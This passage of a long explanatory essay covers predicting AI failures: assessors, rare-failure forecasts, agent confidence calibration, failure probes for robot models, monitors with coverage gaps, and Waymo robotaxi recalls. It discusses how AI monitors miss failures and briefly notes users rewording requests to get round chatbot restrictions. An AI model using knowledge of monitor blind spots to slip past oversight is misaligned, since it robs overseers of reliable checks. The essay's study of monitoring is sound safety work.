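| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From whole tests left out of training | 0.75 | much lower | much lower |

The demand scales were no better than fine-tuned Llama on familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy on new ones. Once the questions had ratings, training an assessor on the scales took four seconds for each language model, compared with 300 hours for Llama.

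The scores look much better than PredictaBoard's, but the two tests aren't equally hard. Zhou and colleagues took their questions from 63 tasks of very different difficulty, so an assessor could do well partly by recognising the task. Even the simple summary of words scored 0.81 on these questions, while similar summaries rarely reached 0.7 when every question came from MMLU-Pro. The language models are also old by now, and the strongest was OpenAI's o1. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026.

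The assessor's accuracy on whole tests left out of its training fell most for models trained to reason, such as o1. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that some tests contain combinations of demands that hardly appear in the others. The assessor would therefore have gaps in its own training data. They expect a more varied set of questions to restore its accuracy, which is reasonable but has not been shown.

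### Failures too rare to appear in tests

An assessor can't learn much about a failure that never occurs in testing. If a chatbot answers 10,000 test questions without once giving dangerous instructions, the assessor can use a standard calculation to conclude with 95% confidence that it does so in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases. But if users ask 10 million questions of the same kind, a failure rate at that limit would still produce about 3,000 dangerous answers.

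Extreme-value theory, which statisticians use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, may give a tighter estimate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies it to language models. The method uses the small chance that a question has of producing a bad answer, even if that answer never appears. Testers can calculate this chance by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive piece of the answer, so they can measure a one-in-a-million chance without asking the question a million times.

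Suppose testers measure this probability for 10,000 questions. They find 100 questions with a probability above one in a million, 10 above one in 100,000 and one above one in 10,000. Each time the probability rises tenfold, the number of questions above it falls to a tenth. If users ask 10 million questions, 1,000 times as many, there should be 1,000 times as many above each level. If the pattern continues at higher probabilities, about one of those questions will have a probability above one in ten.

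Under the same pattern, the 10 million questions would produce about two bad answers in total. A test that asked each of the 10,000 questions once would have about a 1 in 500 chance of producing a bad answer. The forecast of two is far more precise than the earlier limit of 3,000, but only because it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the largest probability measured.

The forecast also assumes that users' questions come from the same source as the test questions. That assumption fails when a user tries hundreds of wordings to get round a chatbot's restrictions. The method doesn't find unknown failures, because testers must choose a bad reply before they can calculate its probability. If a bad reply could take many forms, its total probability is harder to measure.

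### An agent's own confidence

The system itself may also provide warning of failure. Rabanser and colleagues divide the reliability of AI agents into four parts, one of which is the consistency described earlier. Robustness is whether an agent keeps working when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rewords a request. Predictability is whether the agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail, and safety concerns how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

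To measure predictability, they asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. They then checked the ratings' calibration and used AUROC to measure discrimination, meaning how reliably an agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which results to check.

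The 15 models included several from 2026, such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on a set of customer-service tasks. On GAIA, whose 165 tasks involve searching the web and working with files, it didn't improve noticeably, and in some of the newest models it got worse. On tasks like GAIA's, a recent model's confidence may therefore give users a better idea of how often it fails, but not of which answers are wrong.

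Errors in a test can make an agent look overconfident, because a wrong answer key can count a task as failed when the agent rightly claims success. An earlier review had found mistakes in 24 of the customer-service test's 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Calibration looked much better on these 26 than on the original 50. With so few tasks, though, differences between models on this test are uncertain.

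GPT-4 lost some of its calibration in post-training, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that training on human feedback makes measures of a model's uncertainty less reliable. The newer agents' ratings don't contradict this, because they are written statements about a finished task rather than the probabilities a model gives to each piece of text. A company could train a model to make better statements about its confidence without restoring the original probabilities. The signal a user relies on needs to be tested again after each round of training.

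Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, though most coped well with simulated tool failures and changed data formats. A test record is therefore less informative than it seems, because the next user will probably word the request differently.

### Failure probes in robots

If a robot rates its confidence only after finishing a task, the rating comes too late to prevent a failure such as a dropped bowl. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failures early enough to intervene. Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers trained a probe, a small network that reads the larger model's internal activations at each step and scores how likely that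 model is to fail.

The researchers collected 3,180 attempts at tasks such as placing objects and opening drawers, mostly in simulation. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark when each failure became apparent in the videos, then trained the probe only on the steps before that moment. They reasoned that later steps would teach it to recognise failures that had already happened, such as a bowl on the floor, which would be too late to be useful.

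The table below gives early-detection scores for the probe and for a simpler method that checks whether the activations are closer to those of past failures or past successes. A method that caught every failure in time without false alarms would score 100, and one whose alarms were unrelated to failure would score roughly 20. Scores for familiar tasks come from new attempts at tasks used in training.

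| What was new about the unfamiliar tasks | Probe, familiar | Probe, unfamiliar | Distance, familiar | Distance, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The particular task | 68 | 40 | 70 | 31 |
| The combination of familiar parts | 67 | 47 | 64 | 22 |
| The whole skill | 68 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| The task, on a real robot | 48 | 26 | 43 | 20 |

The probe usually did better than other methods on unfamiliar tasks, but its advantage over guessing was much smaller than on familiar ones. On an unfamiliar task with the real robot, it did only slightly better than guessing. Tests on familiar tasks can be misleading. When the researchers left out a whole skill, the distance method had the highest score of all the methods on familiar tasks and one of the lowest on unfamiliar ones.

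Podolinsky and colleagues also tried to guarantee the probe's error rates. A user chooses a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures to catch in time. A statistical procedure looks for an alarm threshold that meets both targets with 90% confidence, or reports that it can't find one. In simulation, it found none in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. When it found a threshold, both targets held every time on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of those runs, and the minimum share of failures caught in time held in 57% to 90%.

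An older procedure, which always returns a threshold, stayed within its limit on false alarms in at most 21% of runs on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the new procedure, because it could decline to return a threshold on the hardest runs. But declining is useful, because the user learns before the robot starts work that the probe isn't good enough.

How far to trust an alarm depends on how common failures are. Let r be the share of attempts that fail, β the minimum share of failures the probe catches and α the limit on false alarms among successful attempts. The chance that an alarm is correct is then at least

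rβ / (rβ + (1 − r)α)

If 20% of attempts fail, β is 0.6 and α is 0.2, at least 43% of alarms are correct. If only 2% of attempts fail, that figure drops to about 6%, even though the probe is no worse. Podolinsky and colleagues calculated that between 58% and 71% of alarms were correct, but failures were common in their tests. On a more reliable robot, the same probe would mostly interrupt work that was going well.

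### Gaps in the predictor's own training data

Assessors, probes and detectors are also learned systems, or at least depend on thresholds fitted to examples, so they can have coverage gaps too. These gaps often overlap with those of the system they monitor. For example, when a robot is given a new kind of task, it has had no practice at that task, and the probe monitoring it has not been trained on any failures at it.

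Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, of which 950 are familiar and 50 are unfamiliar. It fails on 2% of the familiar inputs (19 failures) and 40% of the unfamiliar ones (20 failures). A monitor catches 80% of the failures on familiar inputs but only 40% of those on unfamiliar inputs, so it misses about 4 and 12 respectively. A developer who had tested the monitor only on familiar inputs would expect it to catch 80% of all failures, but it catches about 59%, and about three quarters of the failures it misses come from the 5% of inputs that are unfamiliar.

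Adding a second monitor to watch the first helps only if it has different gaps. This may be possible. An assessor based on demand scales learns from test results, while the chatbot learned from web text, so a question can be unusual for one and ordinary for the other. Developers can also add new failures to a monitor's training data much faster than they can retrain the main system. For example, Podolinsky's probe takes about seven seconds to train.

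A monitor that predicts failures needs examples of them to learn from, and a better system provides fewer. Zhou and colleagues found that too few of their questions were hard enough for the strongest models, which they think made those models' failures harder to predict. Yet o1, which they tested, still failed on about 16% of the questions. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would need about 10 million tests to produce 1,000 failures. A kind of failure that makes up 1% of those would appear only about ten times.

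## Self-driving cars and rare road situations

Waymo's robotaxis are a good test of the argument that engineers can find the gaps in a system's training data and trust the system everywhere else. They carry passengers every day, and US rules require Waymo to report crashes and safety defects, so outsiders can see many of the failures. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes. One drove into floodwater, and another moved off while police were directing traffic. Engineers could easily have listed all these situations in advance, and in several of them the software recognised the hazard before the car did the wrong thing.

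### Choosing where the cars drive

A company can avoid some rare road situations by limiting where and when its cars drive. The roads, weather, speeds and other conditions an automated vehicle is designed for are called its operational design domain. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 4 car does all the driving within its specified conditions, without a human driver, according to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026). Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways in the years they studied, 2021 to 2024. The company began running robotaxis on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

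A company can exclude only conditions that it can identify before the car gets there. Freeways are on the map, and heavy rain is usually in the forecast. But police may direct traffic by hand at any intersection after a crash or a power cut, so restricting a car to certain roads or weather won't keep it out of that situation.

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although nothing in the car has broken. Its term for the underlying weakness is a functional insufficiency. Developers may have specified the wrong behaviour, or the car may be unable to do what they specified. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. The examples here are invented:

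| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests show that the car stops for people at marked crossings | Tests show that the car sometimes drives into deep water |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered a fallen billboard, but the car would avoid it | Nobody has considered a fallen billboard, and the car would hit it |

Developers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by changing the car or by removing the scenario from the operational design domain. They look for unknown unsafe scenarios through test drives, simulation and reports from the road, and can start work on each one they find. The standard requires them to make the remaining risk acceptably low, but not to prove that no unknown unsafe scenario remains. The four-step argument requires that proof.

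A software update can also leave a car unable to handle a situation that it used to manage. Developers will go on treating that situation as safe until they test it again or the car fails on the road.

### Miles without a failure

Counting failures over many miles of driving can put an upper bound on the risk from situations that nobody has thought of. Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a fatal crash in every mile, independently of other miles. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, or about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, its rate of fatal crashes per mile is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

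Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives an n of roughly 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death just to show that it was probably no worse than human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate that low to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths.

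Teoh and colleagues' study covers too few miles to prove much about deaths. They found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, so the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles. People driving in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those people would have had a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance.

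By September 2026 Waymo (2026) was reporting 270 million autonomous miles. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, they would not all count as evidence about the current software, because the company updates it often. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new release every eight weeks, so that each release covers 32 million miles. The 3/n upper bound for one release alone is then about 9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate. Treating every update as a new driver is too strict, since most of the software's behaviour probably stays the same. But adding all the miles together assumes that no update makes the cars worse, and at least one Waymo update did make them worse.

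### New kinds of incident

Mileage gives an overall failure rate but not the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. Engineers can estimate that chance with the Good-Turing method, used earlier for birthdays. If a company has recorded 1,000 failures, and 120 of them are of types seen only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 120/1,000, or 12%.

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide incidents into types. If they count closed lanes at night separately from closed lanes by day, more incidents will be the only one of their type, and the estimate will rise. The method also assumes that the cars and roads stay the same, but engineers try to prevent each type of incident once they have seen it.

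Without fixes, about 880 of the next 1,000 incidents would be of types already on the list and 120 would be of new types. If the fixes prevent 90% of the familiar incidents, 88 of those remain along with the 120 new ones. The total falls to 208, of which 58% are of new types. A company that learns from its failures should have fewer of them, and a larger share of those should be of new types. Waymo's record with school buses and freeway construction doesn't fit this pattern, because the same kinds of incident happened again after it had announced fixes.

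### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded back. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, learned from a news report that a Waymo car had not done so. The agency told Waymo that the car had come from a side street and crossed in front of a stopped bus.

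Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In the cases it described, the cars were stopping or had already stopped for the bus. The software is also designed to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

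Those features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. The problem began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses passed, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

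The violations continued, with at least five after an update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had failed, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Either the remedy didn't fully remove the cause Waymo had identified, or there was another cause.

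### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road.

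Detecting water is easier than judging its depth, so the software may have underestimated the danger. It may instead have estimated the danger correctly but had a bad rule for acting on the estimate, and it is unclear from the filing which happened.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This requires the company to know where floods are likely, but not to improve how the software handles them. In a statement printed in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis*, Waymo called the problem "an area of improvement" and said it was working on further software safeguards.

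Waymo issued an earlier recall because its software sometimes didn't detect thin objects hanging across the car's path. Its cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a similar failure at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 after one failed to identify smoke and drove into an active emergency.

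### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix, five of them on the same day, drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones that the road authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

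In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the Phoenix incidents to a failure to recognise the ramp closures. It said that in the Bay Area the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. A car with the wrong priorities may have identified the cones correctly and still driven between them, for instance to keep clear of a vehicle alongside. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade said that during a ride in May the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance.

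Waymo's changes addressed both explanations. The company updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. It also gave the cars better information about planned closures and relied more on staff who can assist cars remotely. Cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June.

The incidents came in clusters, which is a problem for simple mileage statistics. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car misjudges a layout of cones, others are likely to misjudge it too until somebody intervenes, whereas human drivers differ and may not all make the same mistake. The 3/n rule treats every mile as an independent test, but seven cars passing the same cones provide much less information than seven cars at different sites.

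### Police directing traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car came to an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped. Traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies, a car-news site, gives this account in describing Waymo's recall filing, and a shorter account in The Straits Times agrees.

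Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a Waymo report that probably describes the same collision, although it omits the day in May. The Waymo car was moving at 8 mph in Austin, Texas, and an officer had directed the other driver into the intersection. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles needed towing. Waymo marked the crash as within the car's operational design domain, so the company had not excluded intersections under police control.

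An officer's instruction to stop still applies when a passing truck hides the officer from view. The software either didn't keep the instruction or gave it too little weight once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the collision. The software in the 2018 Uber crash had a similar weakness, because it discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement whenever it reclassified her.

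### The California freeway ban

Less than five months after Waymo's cars returned to freeways, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways, effective 11 November 2026. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson who called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Three cars had entered a closed zone on Route 101 near Burlingame a few days earlier. In its account of Waymo's new recall filing, AutoSpies counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury.

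The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, often so that workers can clear debris. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but when he first encountered one, he slowed down and stayed back. He could do that without knowing the rule, because a police car swerving across the road with its lights on is reason enough for caution.

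Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide but kept testing with people behind the wheel. It had not finished a fix for closed lanes when it filed the recall on 19 November. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

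### Which failures came from gaps in the training data?

Waymo's filings don't show whether gaps in the training data caused these failures. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank on the forms for the school-bus, flood and construction recalls, though it described part of the cause elsewhere. None of the forms mentions training data or identifies which decisions came from a learned network and which from a written rule. The last column of the table is therefore an assessment of what is plausible.

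| Situation | What went wrong | Possible part played by training data |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | The car stopped, then drove on to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Too few examples of what buses and nearby traffic do during a long stop |
| Flooded road | The car detected the water and only slowed down | Too few examples of deep water on faster roads |
| Phoenix ramp closures | The software did not recognise the closures | Too few closure signs, or too little variety among them |
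| Bay Area construction | Wrong priorities, failed recognition or both | Too few closed lanes next to other hazards |
| Police at an intersection | The car moved after losing sight of the officer | Too few examples of an officer disappearing from view |
| Traffic break | The car tried to pass the police; no published cause | Too few traffic breaks |

Phoenix is the strongest candidate for a coverage gap, because the software missed the signs altogether, though the training data might have included many such signs and the network still failed on these. The school-bus case is the weakest candidate, because Waymo's cars had driven past school buses for years, and the behaviour appeared when a new prediction method interacted with a feature that had worked acceptably before. If the developers retrained part of the system for that release, a gap in the new data could have contributed, but a list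 of rarely recorded objects would not have revealed it.

Engineers could easily have foreseen that the cars would meet school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers, but it would have been much harder to foresee that a car would stop correctly for a bus and then leave as a courtesy to it. A test could have found this failure without anyone predicting it. After every update, engineers could make the car wait behind a stopped bus for several minutes, with other traffic around, and check that it stays there. For Waymo, a list of important situations would have been more useful for choosing tests to repeat than for predicting where the cars would fail.

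### The dispute over "edge cases"

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) sent a letter to companies that develop driverless vehicles. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that the agency had documented several cases of driverless vehicles entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency, a term ISO 21448 also uses.

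Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that Waymo calls unscripted situations "edge cases". Four days before the letter, its cars blocked intersections after a fireworks show in San Francisco, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a company spokesperson described the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". On this view, new problems are a normal result of moving into harder driving conditions, and the company deals with them as they appear.

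Emergency scenes can be rare for a single driver but common for a large fleet. Suppose there is one for every 10,000 miles of city driving. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would see one a year, while a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would see 400 a week. A company with a fleet that size can't plausibly claim to have too few recordings of emergency scenes in general.

A self-driving car's training data may include few recordings of any particular arrangement, such as a hose across one lane with an officer waving cars onto the pavement. If "edge case" refers to arrangements like that, Waymo has a point, and there will always be more of them. But people can slow down and keep out of the way without having seen the same arrangement before. If a car handles each arrangement correctly only after its developers have collected examples of it, the main problem is poor generalisation.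 NHTSA is right that rarity is a weak excuse for that, especially since ambulance crews and road workers bear some of the risk.

In its announcement of the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA also mentions that it has begun to develop national performance standards for automated vehicles. An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that such standards should cover exceptional situations as well as ordinary driving. Manufacturers would have to show what a vehicle does when a person's directions conflict with the usual rules, and what happens when its confidence drops.

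### Comparisons with human drivers

Despite these failures, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. A July 2026 preprint by Teoh and colleagues, who work for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, compares Waymo's driverless cars with people driving in the same areas and years. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with people |
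|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| With a known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher |

The overall difference is too large to be luck, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% below the human rate. The cyclist figure is very uncertain because it is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% below the human rate to more than three and a half times that rate. Results also varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes in the sample.

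Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. To make the comparison fair, Teoh and colleagues read a description of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They excluded 78% of the crashes across all the companies in their data as too minor. This judgment is subjective, though they counted doubtful cases against the cars. About half of the Waymo cars in the remaining crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt, which lowers the injury rate. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they caution that a crash rate below that average doesn't by itself make a driverless service "safe".

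Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported on more than 220 million miles driven up to the end of March. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer causing any injury, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's data page gives the difference in serious-injury crashes as 47, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 50. A count that low could easily have been one or eight by chance. Allowing for that, the reduction is between about 82% and 99%, if the estimate for human drivers is right.

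These comparisons don't cover freeways. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them before 2025. Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets. Quartz (2026) reports a related criticism from analysts, who say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. California's ban doesn't contradict the crash figures, because it concerns a kind of road the figures leave out.

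### Low average rates and repeated failures

Even on roads that the statistics cover, a fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one situation. Most of Waymo's failures with school buses and closed lanes didn't cause a crash, so they don't appear in crash statistics. A car that blocks an ambulance for five minutes may do serious harm without crashing.

Even if the failures did count, the cars' crash rate would still be below the human rate. AutoSpies lists 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days up to 9 November. Suppose the fleet drove 20 million miles in that time and every incident had ended in a crash serious enough to report to the police. That would add 0.55 crashes per million miles to the 1.28 that Teoh and colleagues found on ordinary streets. The total of 1.83 is less than half the human rate of 4.06.

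In the notation used earlier, the average is the sum of q(x)f(x), so a situation with a tiny share q(x) of the driving adds little to it even if the chance of failure f(x) is high. If those cars met 110 closed freeway lanes in the 40 days, they entered one in ten, which would be alarming for road workers, but if they met 11,000, they entered only one in a thousand. The published accounts give the number of failures but not the number of closed lanes the cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can tell which rate is closer to the truth.

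As a fleet grows, its repeated failures become more visible. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but also that the crash rate per million miles was falling. If a fleet halves its failure rate per mile but drives six times as far, it will have three times as many failures.

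## When predictable failures justify relying on a system

Even a complete list of the situations in which a self-driving car fails helps justify riding in it or walking near it only if somebody, or some part of the car, can recognise those situations in time and do something better than carry on. The last step of the four-step argument, from knowing where a system fails to trusting it elsewhere, therefore depends partly on the people around the system.

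### Reliance and trust

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. For Baier, trust involves counting on another person's goodwill, so it can be betrayed. One of her examples of reliance is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but not betrayed.

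In this sense, passengers rely on a driverless car but may trust the company that runs it, for instance to tell them about known dangers. Predicting the car's failures can justify relying on it but does much less to justify trusting the company, since people can also predict the behaviour of those who wish them harm. Zhou and colleagues, in their work on predictable AI, cite a European expert group that describes trust as a set of beliefs about benevolence, competence, integrity, reliability and predictability. Knowing where a system fails bears directly on only some of these. The four-step argument can at best show that people should rely on a system.

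Engineers often use "trust" more loosely. In a 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See called a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much use it when they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little ignore it when it would help. Lee and See also considered how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about cities and 65% of questions about villages, and a user asks about both equally often. If the user expects it to be right 80% of the time on both, they have the correct average but will rely on it too much for villages and too little for cities.

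Calibrated reliance means using the system only when it is likely enough to be right. How likely it must be depends on how bad an error would be and what the alternative is.

### Sending difficult cases to a person

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong, while a person would get 4% wrong. If all the system's errors fall within 150 cases that staff can recognise beforehand, staff can send those cases to the person, who will get about 6 wrong, and leave the other 850 to the system, which will get them all right.

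A second system also makes 100 errors, but they are spread evenly across all 1,000 cases. Sending 150 cases to the person removes only about 15 of them. The other 85 remain, and the person adds 6, for a total of 91.

Real warnings are imperfect. Suppose the staff still send 150 cases to the person, but those cases contain only 80 of the first system's 100 errors. The 20 errors in the cases they didn't send, plus the 6 the person makes, total 26.

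| Arrangement | Cases sent to the person | Person's errors | System's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Person alone | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| All errors in 150 recognisable cases | 150 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Same system, warning misses a fifth of errors | 150 | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Errors spread evenly | 150 | 6 | 85 | 91 |

The two systems have the same accuracy, but only the first is worth using here if the aim is to make fewer errors than the person would alone. More generally, if staff send r cases to a person with error rate h, and the warning misses a share m of the system's E errors, the total is

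rh + mE

With these numbers, the first system and the person together do better than the person alone if 6 + 100m is less than 40, so the warning must catch at least about two thirds of the system's errors.

The example assumes that the person finds the 150 cases no harder than the rest, which may be wrong, since a blurred scan is difficult for a doctor too. Suppose the person makes 40 errors when handling all 1,000 cases, but 30 of them are in the 150 difficult ones. If the warning misses a fifth of the system's errors, the person's 30 errors and the system's 20 missed errors add up to 50, so the person would do better without the system, making only 40.

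The person also needs time. A doctor can take several minutes over a scan, but a passenger who suddenly has to take over a car may have only a second or two.

### Learning where a system fails

Users can refer difficult cases themselves only if they can recognise them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn a system's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. Their participants played a game in which an AI adviser classified objects as defective or not. A player could accept the AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting earns money on average only if the AI's chance of being right, p, is above 80%, because 4p must exceed 16(1 − p).

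The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. Players improved with practice. In one game, where Marvin always failed on small circles, one player learned to override it on small red circles but then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes before about round 45.

Players earned more when one combination of features, such as red and square, marked all of Marvin's errors than when two combinations did. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. They also learned error boundaries more easily when Marvin always failed on one side of the boundary and never on the other.

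These players had good conditions for learning, because they found out after every choice whether it was right, whereas a user who asks a chatbot for the town engineer's birthday may never discover that the date was wrong. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove careless ones, which probably made people look better at the task.

Real systems often lack a clear boundary between where they work and where they fail. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models three times each as tools for automating medical assessment. Several looked excellent in one run and failed outright in another. A user who had seen only a good run would have had no reason to expect the failure.

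### Expectations based on human difficulty

People often expect a machine to find the same things difficult as they do. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this expectation would help users of 32 language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting text. The researchers measured difficulty by how often people expected a person to fail.

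The models made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder, but they also failed on easy ones. The only clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions of low to medium difficulty. Models trained to follow instructions declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers.

In a second experiment, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones. They did well only with easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. A user therefore couldn't safely stop checking answers to easy questions, and checking answers to hard ones didn't reliably catch the errors. The study left out models that use tools or were trained to reason, so its error rates are now out of date. A chatbot with a calculator, for example, should have little trouble with addition.

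*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. Participants estimated an unnamed model's chance of answering a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements and trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. They then compared the predicted expectations with the results of eight models.

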